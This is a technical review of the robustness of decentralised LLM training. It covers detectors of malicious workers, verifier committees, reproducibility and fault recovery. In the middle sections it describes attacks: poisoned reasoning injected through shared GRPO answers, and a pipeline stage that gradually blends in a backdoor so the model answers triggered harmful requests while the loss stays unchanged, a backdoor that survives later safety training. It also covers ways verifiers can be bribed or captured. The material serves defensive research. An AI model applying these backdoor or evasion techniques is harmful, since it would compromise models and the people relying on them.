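In the 2023 preprint *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters split across six machines. An attacker at a middle stage either reversed the sign of its activations or sent noise in the backward pass. Attacking 70% of training steps usually did severe damage. For one small model, perplexity rose from 23 to about 1,384 under both attacks. At 30% the results were inconsistent, and some attacked models finished with a lower perplexity than the clean one. Lu and colleagues suspect that the clean models had overfitted (memorised their training text). Because the clean runs are a weak baseline, it is impossible to tell how much harm the milder attacks did.

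One defence gives each stage a copy of the previous stage's layers so that it can redo that stage's work and compare the results. This catches any mismatch but uses extra computing power.

Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL to avoid that cost. A trusted verifier sits between each pair of stages and keeps a moving average of the signals that pass through it. For stage $s$ with $d_s$ workers,

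$$m_t^{(s)} = \beta\, m_{t-1}^{(s)} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{d_s}\sum_{r=1}^{d_s} h_t^{(s,r)},$$

where $h_t^{(s,r)}$ is the activation that worker $r$ sends at step $t$. With $\beta = 0.9$, the value used for activations, the average mostly covers the last ten steps or so. The verifier keeps a second average for gradients, with $\beta = 0.8$. This memory matters a great deal. When the team set $\beta$ to zero, so that the verifier compared workers only with the current step's average, precision against workers that resent old activations fell from 100% to 23%, and the model's loss finished at 6.25 instead of 3.83.

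The verifier uses four measures of how far each worker's signal lies from the moving average. Suppose the average is (2, −1, 1, −2), and one attacker reverses every sign while another triples every value.

| Distance | What it compares | Signs reversed | Values tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | The average gap between matching entries | 3 | 3 |
| Normalised Euclidean distance | The average squared gap, after rescaling both signals to the same mean and spread | 4 | 0 |
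| Sliced Wasserstein distance | The overall spread of values, ignoring their order | 0 | 3 |
| Sign-flip ratio | The share of entries with the opposite sign | 100% | 0% |

The table simplifies the Wasserstein distance, which in practice compares random projections of much longer signals. Each of the last three distances misses one of the two attacks, and the first does not distinguish between them. A worker counts as suspicious if it exceeds the limit on any one distance. Against a mixture of attacks, the best single distance reached an F1 of 79%, and all four together reached 88%.

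The limits adjust themselves. For each distance, the verifier keeps the values that it accepted over the past 100 steps and finds their quartiles $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, which cut the sorted list into four equal parts. It flags a worker whose distance $\Gamma$ satisfies

$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3 - q_1).$$

The conventional value of $k$ is 1.5, and SENTINEL raises or lowers it to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%. If the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, the accepted range with $k = 1.5$ is 0.55 to 1.45. Because the range has a lower limit, a worker that copied the average back could also be flagged.

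A single flag leads to a ban only if the deviation is about 100 times the limit. Milder deviations add to a violation counter, which triggers a ban at five and drops by one after 100 clean steps. This drop protects honest workers only if false alarms are rare. If an honest worker crossed a limit by chance in 1% of steps, independently each time, clean spells would cancel only about six in ten violations, and the worker would probably be banned within a few thousand steps. At 0.1%, clean spells would cancel nearly all violations. SENTINEL banned no honest worker in an attack-free run, so the false-alarm rate there must have been well under 1%.

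To stop errors from cascading, a verifier that catches a bad signal alerts the verifiers further along so they don't flag their own workers for that batch. In the backward pass, the first verifier sends the stored average gradient instead of the real one, and training continues without the attacker seeing anything unusual.

### How well SENTINEL performed

The paper reports F1 scores consistently above 90% in its introduction but above 85% in its conclusion. In the main test, which used a 600-million-parameter model and 128 workers, F1 exceeded 90% for 11 of 12 attacks on activations but only five of 12 attacks on gradients. The scores varied even more widely across the other tests.

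| Test | Workers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, zeros sent as activations | 128 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 billion, mixed attacks | 128 | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| 0.6 billion, 10% of gradient signs flipped | 128 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion, noise added to activations | 256 | 100% | 25.6% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion, mixed activation attacks | 176 | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% |
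| 0.6 billion on dispersed machines, gradient attacks | 128 | 100% | 75.0% | 85.7% |
| 0.6 billion on dispersed machines, gradient and activation attacks | 128 | 100% | 66.7% | 80.0% |

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that low scores matter little because undetected attacks do little harm. Their theory partly supports this by showing that undetected attackers can pull the final model away from a good solution only by an amount proportional to the detection limit.

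The four gradient attacks that the detector missed, with an F1 of zero, still raised the final loss to between 3.89 and 3.99, against 3.82 for a run with no attack. That means a perplexity 7% to 18% higher. For comparison, cutting DiLoCo's communication twentyfold raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The detector probably misses these attacks because honest gradients are mostly noise around an average near zero. About half of their signs already disagree with the average, and reversing some of them changes little that the verifier can measure.

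The 4-billion-parameter run suggests that attackers did little damage, since the final loss was 3.71 with them and 3.67 without. But the run lasted only 5,000 steps and used small batches because of the cost. The test on 128 dispersed machines had 16 stages of eight workers each and ran for 2,500 steps. The attacks disrupted training without verification, but the loss fell smoothly when verification was used. No honest worker was among those banned.

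### What SENTINEL assumes

SENTINEL relies on fewer than half of the workers at every stage being malicious. The experiments always meet this condition because they use a fixed number of attackers per stage, such as two in every eight workers. In a real network, the number at each stage would depend on where the coordinator assigned the attackers. If 32 of 128 workers are attackers and the coordinator assigns workers at random to 16 stages of eight, the chance that attackers make up half or more of at least one stage is about 84%. With 13 attackers, it is still about 6%.

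Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many attackers random assignment can handle safely. With $p$ stages of $d$ workers each, every stage keeps its honest majority with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if the number of attackers $b$ satisfies

$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}.$$

For 16 stages of eight workers and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula gives no guarantee. It allows 19 attackers among 256 workers (7%) with 16 workers per stage, and about 33% with 100 per stage. The bound is conservative, but it agrees with the direct calculation that tolerating 25% or more attackers requires far more workers per stage than any of these experiments had.

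The other assumptions (trusted verifiers, honest workers at the first and last stages, and an honest warm-up) all require someone in charge. Workers at the first and last stages must be honest because they handle the raw text and calculate the loss. The detector needs the warm-up because signals change so quickly early in training that it would flag many honest workers. Dolatabadi and colleagues answer that organisers commonly start a run on their own machines and open it to volunteers once it is stable. This is reasonable for a company that runs a network, but the results don't show how well the detector would work without such a company.

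Because SWARM's routing is flexible, an undetected attacker can also contaminate the moving averages of every verifier, which might then accuse all the honest workers in a stage. In a fixed grid, the damage would stay within one pipeline. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe this risk but leave its study to later work.

### Answers shared in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions and learns from the answers that score well. Peers can share this work with little communication because they exchange text instead of parameters. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested how easily a malicious peer can corrupt this training. Two of the three work at Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised training.

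They used a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The peers produce a group of answers to each question, and a simple rule gives each answer a reward $r_i$, typically 1 if the final result is right and the format is correct, and 0 otherwise. The model then learns from each answer in proportion to

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. This single number applies to every token in the answer, so an attacker can submit a correct result with something unwanted in the reasoning, and the model learns both.

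Attackers gain influence out of proportion to their numbers. Suppose attackers write three of the 12 answers in a group and make sure that theirs are right. If honest peers get three of their nine right, six answers earn a reward and score +1, while the other six score −1. The attackers wrote a quarter of all the answers but half of those that the model learns to imitate. Their advantage is greatest early in training, when honest answers are often wrong.

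Blagoev and colleagues ran four peers, one of them malicious, with models of 1.5 billion parameters, and repeated each experiment with five seeds. They tested two defences. In the first, each peer checks whether its own copy of the model ranks every token of an answer among the 50 most likely. In the second, a separate model with 14 billion parameters evaluates each answer and cancels the reward of any it classifies as malicious.

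| What the attacker taught | Effect on honest models without a defence | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase in the reasoning | In almost 100% of answers within 40 steps | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A false sum | About 90% success | Failed | Attack worked until about step 50, then faded |
| Use of an outside code library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
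| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

The token check fails where the unwanted text is plausible, because a model already gives some probability to a wrong digit, and the long answers came from the trained model. The check also requires every peer to hold the same model, which the judge does not. But the judge accepted only about 75% of good solutions taken from the dataset, so honest peers would lose the reward for about a quarter of their good solutions. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of the good solutions, but it also accepted 37% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase, while the smaller judge accepted under 4% of them.

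When all peers answered the same questions, the attack failed if the attacker's share was very low, because poisoned answers competed with honest ones in the same group. When each peer chose its own questions, the attacker controlled whole groups, and its success barely fell as its share shrank. An organiser can remove much of that advantage by assigning each question to several peers.

None of the attackers tried to get around the defences. Blagoev and colleagues point out that an attacker might write answers designed to manipulate the judge, so the judge's results are an upper estimate of how useful it is.

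### Backdoors that leave the loss unchanged

The SENTINEL tests measure disruption, which can be detected from a rising loss. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* shows that the loss can fail to reveal a backdoor. The experiment split a chat model with one billion parameters into four stages, and the attacker controlled only the second. While the peers fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance, the attacker gradually blended a version it had prepared beforehand into its stage. The finished model answered 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with about 20% for a model fine-tuned without an attack. The validation loss, measured on held-out text, was almost the same for both models.

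Extra safety training afterwards did not remove the backdoor, which still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. The same training did remove it when the attacker inserted the whole change at the start. A tester who tried only this cruder attack would wrongly conclude that routine safety training is an adequate defence.

Neither paper tested whether SENTINEL would stop this attack. In the backdoor experiment, the attacker was the only worker holding its stage. With eight workers per stage, averaging parameter gradients with the other seven would dilute the attacker's changes, and a robust aggregation rule could limit them further. But a stage that behaves almost normally on ordinary text also sends almost normal activations, so SENTINEL might miss it because it looks for abnormal ones.

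A backdoor test has to measure how often the trigger works, how the model behaves without it, and how the model responds to similar phrases. Souly and colleagues measured all three. The test also has to run long enough for a slow backdoor to appear, then continue with clean training to see whether the backdoor lasts. Researchers who planted the backdoor can do all this because they know the trigger. The operator of a live run doesn't know it and has to guess what behaviour an attacker would want, as CHORUS does with refusals.

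## How many verifiers does a network need?

A network needs only a few verifiers to catch a peer that keeps cheating, but many more to settle a dispute fairly. One honest verifier can expose a bad piece of work by redoing it, so catching cheats depends on how often somebody checks. A fair settlement also requires most of the verifiers who vote to be honest. SENTINEL avoids the problem of dishonest voters by using verifiers that the network's coordinator controls, but an open network that draws its verifiers from strangers has to check often enough and also secure an honest majority.

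### The chance that someone checks the bad work

Suppose a verifier rechecks each update with probability $p$, the *verification rate*, and a recheck always exposes bad work. A peer that sends $k$ bad updates has to escape $k$ independent draws, so

$$P(\text{caught}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Verification rate | Average bad updates sent before a check catches the peer, including the last | Bad updates needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
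|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 5% | 20 | 59 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 25% | 4 | 11 |

Randomly checking even a small share of updates catches a peer that keeps cheating. But if the network checks 5% of updates, a peer that cheats once goes undetected 95% of the time. Random checks therefore need a second defence that limits the damage from any single update, such as a cap on its size.

Dishonest verifiers do little harm here. If a fraction $\delta$ of them approve everything, the effective checking rate falls from $p$ to $p(1-\delta)$. With 20% dishonest verifiers, a 5% rate works like a 4% rate, and the average saboteur has sent 25 bad updates instead of 20 by the time it is caught.

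Qin, Yang and Tang (2026) apply the same formula to a dishonest server in federated learning in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*. In each round, one secretly chosen participant plants a small temporary backdoor in its own update and checks whether the combined model responds to the trigger. If the server has dropped that participant's update, the model doesn't respond. A server that drops a random 10% of participants every round has a 99.997% chance of being caught within 100 rounds. Because the participant enlarges the planted signal to survive averaging, a rule that caps update size might erase it and make an honest server appear to have dropped the update.

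A verifier can also check part of a piece of work. Divide the work into $K$ segments, of which $f$ are bad, and let each of $q$ verifiers check $r$ different segments at random. One verifier misses all the bad segments with probability $\binom{K-f}{r}/\binom{K}{r}$, so

$$P(\text{caught}) = 1-\left(\frac{\binom{K-f}{r}}{\binom{K}{r}}\right)^{q}.$$

*Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) tested this formula on model-generated text, not on training. With two of 20 segments altered, five verifiers checking one segment each caught the change about 41% of the time, and ten caught it about 65%. When ten verifiers checked two segments each, the rate rose to 88%. The results come from 10,000 simulated draws per setting, so they confirm the arithmetic but show little about how a real attacker would behave.

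Independent verifiers waste effort because they often pick the same segments. If the network gave ten verifiers ten different segments, they would catch the change 76% of the time instead of 65%. Twenty different segments would cover the whole text and catch the change every time, for the same work as the 88% setting. Overlap is still useful when some verifiers may be lying, because a second verifier can catch what the first one covered up.

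In training, a segment would be a series of consecutive local steps. A verifier could rerun 50 of a DiLoCo peer's 500 steps, but only if the peer had saved the model and the optimiser's state before the first of those 50.

### The chance that the judges are honest

Now suppose the network draws a committee of $c$ verifiers at random from a large pool, a fraction $\delta$ of which is malicious. The malicious members hold a majority with probability

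$$P(\text{captured}) = \sum_{i>c/2}^{c}\binom{c}{i}\,\delta^i(1-\delta)^{c-i}.$$

With a two-thirds quorum, a verdict counts only if at least two thirds of the members support it. This makes it much harder for attackers to force a false verdict but easier for them to prevent any verdict. The table assumes that 20% of the pool is malicious.

| Committee size | Attackers hold a majority | Attackers alone reach two thirds | Attackers can block a two-thirds verdict |
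|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.7% | 26% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 0.02% | 16% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 0.0005% | 4.3% |

Whether the quorum helps depends on what the network does when the vote reaches no verdict. If it discards the update, attackers can only waste honest work. If it keeps the update unless two thirds vote to reject it, attackers only have to block that majority. With 21 members, they can do this 4.3% of the time, over 40 times as often as they would win a simple majority.

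Absent members can block a vote just as hostile ones can. If another 10% of the pool is honest but offline, the chance that a committee of 21 cannot reach two thirds rises from 4.3% to 28%. A network whose members often leave therefore needs larger committees, a lower quorum or a way to replace missing members quickly.

### Why the real odds are worse

The table gives the odds of capture for one vote, but a training run may hold thousands. If a new committee of 21 votes in each of 1,000 rounds, the chance that attackers capture the committee in at least one round is about 62%. Keeping that chance below 1% takes a committee of 41.

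An attacker can raise the malicious share of a pool by registering Sybil identities. Suppose a pool has 1,000 verifiers, 200 of them malicious, and the attacker registers 400 more accounts. The malicious share rises from 20% to 43%, and the chance of capturing a committee of 21 rises from 0.1% to about 25%. A bigger committee is a weak defence, and no committee size helps once attackers hold half the pool.

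The formula accounts for malicious members voting together, but not for attackers recruiting honest members. An attacker who knows the committee in advance has to bribe only 11 of its 21 members, however large the network is. An attacker who sees the committee before sending an update can also wait for a favourable one, which turns up about once in 1,000 draws. The network should therefore make each peer commit to its update, for example by publishing a hash (a short fingerprint of the data), before drawing the verifiers.

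If all 21 members of a committee redo the work, checking 5% of updates adds 105% to the compute needed for training. If one verifier checks each sampled update and the committee redoes the work only when that verifier objects, the extra compute is about 6%, assuming 1% of checks lead to an objection. A dishonest first verifier can approve bad work, but that only slightly lowers the effective verification rate.

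### Random validators

An early design of this kind is BTARD, a Byzantine-tolerant version of all-reduce that Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues present in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021). After each training step, the peers jointly generate a random number to choose a few *validators*. Each validator recomputes another peer's gradient instead of training on its own data. If the hash of its result differs from the one the peer published, the validator accuses that peer. All the other peers then redo the calculation, and they ban the accused peer if the accusation is right or the validator if it is wrong. The peers also combine their gradients with centred clipping, which limits the damage a malicious peer can do before it is banned.

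The main tests trained an image classifier on 16 peers, seven of which attacked at every step until the others banned them. Malicious validators never accused anyone. With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough against every attack except ALIE, which sends small, coordinated biases. Two validators were enough against ALIE, but they used an eighth of the network's computing power. With only three attackers, or with seven that attacked at every tenth step, one validator was enough in all cases.

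This comparison of one and two validators comes closest to a measured sweep of verification rates, but it covers only two values in a small network. Gorbunov and colleagues also trained ALBERT-large, an older language model, on 64 machines. Four validators per step were enough to remove all 31 attackers in 100 to 150 steps. A simple calculation based on random draws gives about 50 steps, so the formulas are better treated as a best case. The language-model tests also left out ALIE, the attack that had required a second validator.

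Settling an accusation would take more computation in current systems. BTARD peers exchange gradients at every step, so each peer has to do only one gradient calculation to settle an accusation. With DiLoCo, every peer would have to rerun a whole round of local training.

BTARD also lets any peer remove another for breaking the protocol, for example by not sending data on time, but the peer that does so is banned too. Each use of this rule removes at least one malicious peer, so a malicious minority can never become a majority this way. But in the 16-peer network, the seven attackers could each remove an honest peer, leaving only two peers to finish training.

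Gorbunov and colleagues propose a probation period to defend against Sybil attacks. A newcomer computes gradients that the network checks but does not use, and it becomes trusted only after random validators have approved $T$ of them in a row. An attacker that splits one graphics card evenly between two identities can do only half of each one's work, so each identity passes all its checks with probability $0.5^T$. For $T=10$ that is about 0.1%, whereas a single honest identity would always pass. With 64 peers, four validators per step and 20% malicious peers, probation would last about 200 steps.

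Probation ties influence to computing power, so it does not stop an attacker with a lot of hardware. A banned attacker can also come back by serving another probation. The scheme is a heuristic, and the paper's convergence proofs do not cover it.

### Scoring updates by their effect on the loss

Gauntlet does not rerun a peer's work. Its validators test whether the update improves the model, as Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. For an update $\Delta_i$ from peer $i$ and a random sample of training text $D$, the score is

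$$\text{score}_i = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta_i, D),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the current model and $\beta$ is a small step size. A positive score means that the update reduced the loss. The test needs only a few passes through the model, however many steps the peer took. It also lets peers depart from the standard recipe, for instance by processing more text than the organiser asked for, which a check based on exact reruns would punish.

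Gauntlet's first live run, which anyone could join, trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. In each round, the validators scored five random peers, and the network averaged the updates of the 15 peers with the best running scores. Raw scores varied a lot from round to round, but the ranking of peers within a round was more stable, so the validators fed each ranking into a rating system similar to those used for competitive games.

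If 25 peers are active, scoring five per round covers each peer once every five rounds on average. A peer would still have about an 11% chance of going ten rounds without a full check, and it would keep its place in the top 15 during that time unless it failed a lighter check. The lighter checks cover more peers and always include the current top 15. They test whether the update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether a few values from the peer's model match the validator's. Each failure multiplies part of the peer's score by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut that part by about three quarters.

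Updates are visible to everyone before the round ends, so a lazy peer could copy someone else's. To discourage this, the network assigns each peer its own text, and the validator checks whether the peer's update reduces the loss more on that text than on random text. A peer that trained on its assigned text should usually pass, while a copied update should reduce the loss no more on the assigned text than on random text. The payment formula also squares scores, so one strong peer earns more than two peers that are each half as good. This encourages an honest participant with ten graphics cards to run them as one peer, but a saboteur who does not care about payment can ignore it.

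A peer could still overwhelm the average with one enormous update before its rating fell. Gauntlet therefore rescales all updates to the same length before averaging them, which limits each of the 15 peers to a fifteenth of the total. *Covenant-72B* used a variant that scales updates relative to their median size. In that run, an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates each round and 16.9 contributed to the model, although there was room for 20. The validator was evidently rejecting some submissions, but the published figures don't include a false-positive rate because they don't separate cheating peers from honest ones that were late or slightly worse than the rest.

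Neither live run measured how the verification rate affects robustness. Lidin and colleagues report only one setting, five peers per round. Their controlled simulation compared an ordinary peer with one that processed twice as much text and one that had fallen three rounds behind, and none of the three was an attacker.

Loss scoring can miss poisoning. A peer that trains properly on its assigned text but adds a few poisoned documents would still reduce the loss, so it would probably pass both tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may escape the scoring.

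Having several validators also does little to protect the model if only one of them decides what goes into it. Several validators score peers, and each puts up a *stake*, a deposit of tokens that it can lose for misconduct. A consensus procedure combines their scores to decide payments, but in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the largest stake was the only one that chose which 15 peers to average into the model.

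### When honest peers get different answers

Rerunning work exposes a cheat only if honest machines get matching results, and often they don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1, but $10^8 + (-10^8 + 1)$ gives 0, because the 1 disappears when the computer rounds the sum in brackets. Different graphics cards add long lists of numbers in different orders. When Chong and colleagues generated text on one Nvidia model and checked it on another, honest output failed the check.

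One solution is to accept results that are close enough. Psyche, Nous Research's training network, takes this approach. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes two kinds of check. In one, randomly chosen *witnesses* record which peers' results have arrived, using a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can wrongly report an item as present. If too few witnesses report, the network stops training, saves the model and waits. This protects the run from missing data, but a witness record does not show that a result is correct.

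Psyche's design checks correctness by having several peers process the same data and comparing their compressed updates. One measure is the overlap between the sets of entries that two peers send. If one sends entries 1, 4, 7 and 9 and the other sends 1, 4, 7 and 8, they share three of five distinct entries, an overlap of 60%. A second measure compares the values, and a third counts the positions that differ. Nous Research plans to find the normal range for honest peers by experiment.

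At Psyche's launch, Nous Research called practical verification "still an open problem" and gave no figure for the share of work the network would duplicate. It screened compute providers for the test network, according to its *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*. Psyche's early results therefore cannot show how many verifiers an open network would need.

If the tolerance is too tight, honest peers fail, and if it is too loose, an attacker can push every update slightly in the same direction. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest peer, about 63% of honest peers will be flagged at least once in 100 checks. Requiring two of three verifiers to agree cuts this to about 3% if the verifiers' errors are independent. They may not be, because a peer with an unusual graphics card could differ from all three verifiers in the same way every time.

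### Settling disputes with one honest peer

The other solution is to make every machine produce identical results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system from Gensyn, combines this with a way to settle disputes that does not need an honest majority. A client gives the same training job to two or more providers and accepts their results if they match. If they differ, a referee finds where the calculations first diverged and redoes only that part.

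Suppose two providers each run the same 8,000 training steps and save 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. They send the referee hashes of these checkpoints, and the first mismatch narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The providers rerun those steps with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps, and then rerun those 20 to find the step where they diverged. In total, each reruns about 420 steps, or 5% of the job. They then compare hashes for every operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, until they find the first that differs. The referee redoes that operation and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

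Verde gives the right answer if at least one provider is honest. With 20% malicious providers chosen at random, the chance that all of them are malicious is 4% for two providers, 0.8% for three and 0.03% for five. A majority vote among five would take the same amount of computing and fail 5.8% of the time. These figures assume that providers fail independently, but Arun and colleagues warn that they might collude or share a fault, for instance by renting machines in the same data centre. If all providers return the same wrong answer, no dispute starts.

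This guarantee requires at least twice the computing, plus the overhead of making results exactly reproducible. Gensyn's library, RepOps, makes results reproducible by having every graphics card add numbers in the same order, which slows the computation.

| Training task | Graphics card | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4, 16 GB | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
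| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

Two providers training the one-billion-parameter model would use about 3.3 times the computing of one ordinary run on A100 cards, and about 9.5 times on T4 cards. Both figures are far below the 10,000 times or more that Arun and colleagues estimate for a cryptographic proof that the work is correct. A network could also reduce the extra computing by sending only a random sample of its work to a second provider. At a 5% sampling rate, duplication adds 5%, but every provider still needs RepOps for all its work because it cannot know in advance which part the network will sample.

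The published version works only when each provider uses a single graphics card and 32-bit numbers. Peers in the Covenant-72B run had at least eight cards each, so it could not have checked them. Arun and colleagues leave for future work both multi-card training and how to pay providers for taking part in disputes. Gensyn has since documented a reproducible environment for running finished models, and reports that no official swarms (groups of cooperating machines) are currently running.

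### Paying verifiers to do the work

The formulas assume that verifiers really check, but a verifier can save money by approving everything. If nearly all work is honest, those approvals are nearly always correct. Suppose a check uses 0.4 units of computing and 1% of the work is bad. Skipping the check then risks a penalty only 1% of the time, so even if someone always discovers the mistake later, the penalty has to exceed 0.4/0.01 = 40 units to make checking worthwhile. Better security elsewhere raises the required penalty, because a lazy verifier is less likely to be caught when cheating is rarer.

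A network can lower the necessary penalty by secretly planting bad work. If planted errors raised the share of bad work to 10%, a penalty of just over 4 units would be enough. The network would have to make the planted errors look like real ones and keep them out of the model.

A network can also ask verifiers for evidence that they can get only by doing the calculation. *VeriLLM*, a protocol by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) for checking text that a model generates, requires each verifier to submit randomly sampled values from inside the model along with its verdict. Verifiers commit to their answers before anyone reveals theirs, so they cannot copy one another. The same machines generate and check text without being able to tell which job they have received, so they cannot be careless only when checking.

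VeriLLM lets a participant appeal to a second committee drawn from the whole network. If each committee has five members and 20% of the pool is malicious, attackers hold a majority on both committees about 0.3% of the time, compared with 5.8% for a single committee. Wang and colleagues argue that one round of appeal is enough, because verifiers who expect an honest majority on appeal earn most by voting honestly the first time. This reasoning covers verifiers who want to be paid, but a saboteur who wants a backdoor in the model may accept the loss. The appeal also helps only if someone honest notices the bad verdict and pays to challenge it.

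The protocol's checks take about 1% of the computing time needed to generate the text, but checks on training could not match this. A model generates text one token at a time, while a verifier that already has the full text can process all its tokens at once. A training step already processes all its tokens at once, so redoing it takes as much computing time as the original step.

Penalties also affect honest verifiers. The 40-unit penalty is 100 times the cost of a check. If a verifier is penalised whenever its result differs from the others', and an unusual graphics card causes this 1% of the time, its expected loss equals the cost of checking. Honest owners of unusual hardware would have good reason to leave, which would shrink the pool and raise its malicious share.

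## How do training systems cope when nodes fail or leave?

In lock-step training, one failed chip stops all the others. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 this way on 16,384 GPUs. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on Pluralis's system for training over the internet, cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates that saving copies of the model and recovering from failures took only about 2.1% of the training time.

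### Why failures cost more in larger systems

The average time between failures in a cluster is the average for one chip divided by the number of chips. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year produce a failure every 26 seconds. That rate is a pessimistic assumption, since Llama 3's record works out to one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years.

This rule also assumes that chips are as reliable in large clusters as in small ones, which may be too optimistic. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours. The rule would then predict one every 50 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, but Meta estimates one every 18 minutes.

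Recovery also takes longer as a cluster grows. Connecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, while connecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. At the larger size, a full restart took up to ten minutes, which would leave eight minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. The same method had kept 95% to 97% of training time useful on 32,000 GPUs.

### Restarting only the part that failed

To cope with failures, Meta divides the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs that together hold a full copy of the model. The replicas still combine their gradients at every step. When a GPU fails, its replica goes offline to restart, and the others continue without it after a 60-second timeout confirms the failure. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the pause from ten minutes to three and raised useful training time from 44% to 80%. The evidence on model quality comes from much smaller runs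 on 256 GPUs, where failures made training more erratic but did not significantly harm the final model.

PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama* describes a harsher test of the same idea. Engineers used torchft, PyTorch's fault-tolerance library, to train a one-billion-parameter model on 300 GPUs in 30 groups of ten, and repeatedly cancelled groups during training.

| | One failure every 60 seconds | One failure every 15 seconds, on average |
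|---|---|---|
| Failures injected | 1,100 | 1,015 |
| Average number of groups taking part | 29.6 of 30 | 18.9 of 30 |
| Share of steps completed | 82.3% | 30.2% |
| Average time per step | 10.9 s | 15.5 s |
| Training efficiency | 81.2% | 13.4% |

torchft discards a step for every group if an error interrupts it. With steps of about 11 seconds and a failure every 60, it should lose about one step in six, which is what happened. When failures came as often as steps, most steps were lost, the surviving ones had fewer groups, and each took longer. Multiplying those three losses together gives the 13.4%. The loss still fell, though more slowly.

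The engineers had switched off saved checkpoints, so a restarted group copied the current weights from a healthy one. This works only while at least one group is healthy. The test always had one, because the engineers never attacked the group that kept the logs.

When a pipeline loses a stage, there may be no healthy copy of its weights. Gensyn's *CheckFree* approximates them from the weights of the neighbouring stages. Gensyn reports that training finished up to 1.6 times faster than with conventional checkpointing when stages failed often.

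### How Decoupled DiLoCo avoids waiting

Meta's system and torchft's main mode both combine gradients at every step, which suits fast networks. Decoupled DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, keeps DiLoCo's infrequent communication but doesn't require peers to stay in step. Each peer, called a learner, is a group of chips with its own copy of the model. A separate program, the synchroniser, runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared version. The Google team cut the model into 24 fragments and exchanged one per training step, so the whole model took 24 steps to synchronise.

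1. Each learner trains on its own share of the data without pausing for the others. After every step it reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most experiments the quorum was one.
3. It then waits a little longer, for a *grace window*, so that slightly slower learners can be included.
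4. It fetches the fragment from every learner that has reported, works out each one's pseudo-gradient, and combines them in a weighted average.
5. It applies the outer optimiser and sends the new fragment to all the learners, which overwrite their own copies when it arrives.

The grace window uses time that would otherwise be spare. An exchange may overlap with two training steps, so the slack is

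$$\xi_{\text{slack}} = 2\,\xi_{\text{step}} - (\xi_{\text{quorum}} + \xi_{\text{sync}}),$$

where the three terms on the right are the time for one step, for reaching the quorum and for synchronising a fragment. If a step takes ten seconds, the quorum one and the exchange nine, the slack is ten seconds, and the synchroniser can wait for some fraction of it without leaving any learner idle.

A test with eight learners on two generations of Google's chips shows how much the window matters. The slowest learners ran 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added a further 10% variation in speed. The model had two billion parameters, and the scores are averages over standard text and vision tests.

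| Synchroniser's rule | Goodput | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one learner | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one learner, then a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the window, the synchroniser often merged one learner's update at a time. Goodput was perfect but the model was clearly worse, so measuring only goodput would have led to choosing the wrong rule.

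### Weighting learners that have done unequal work

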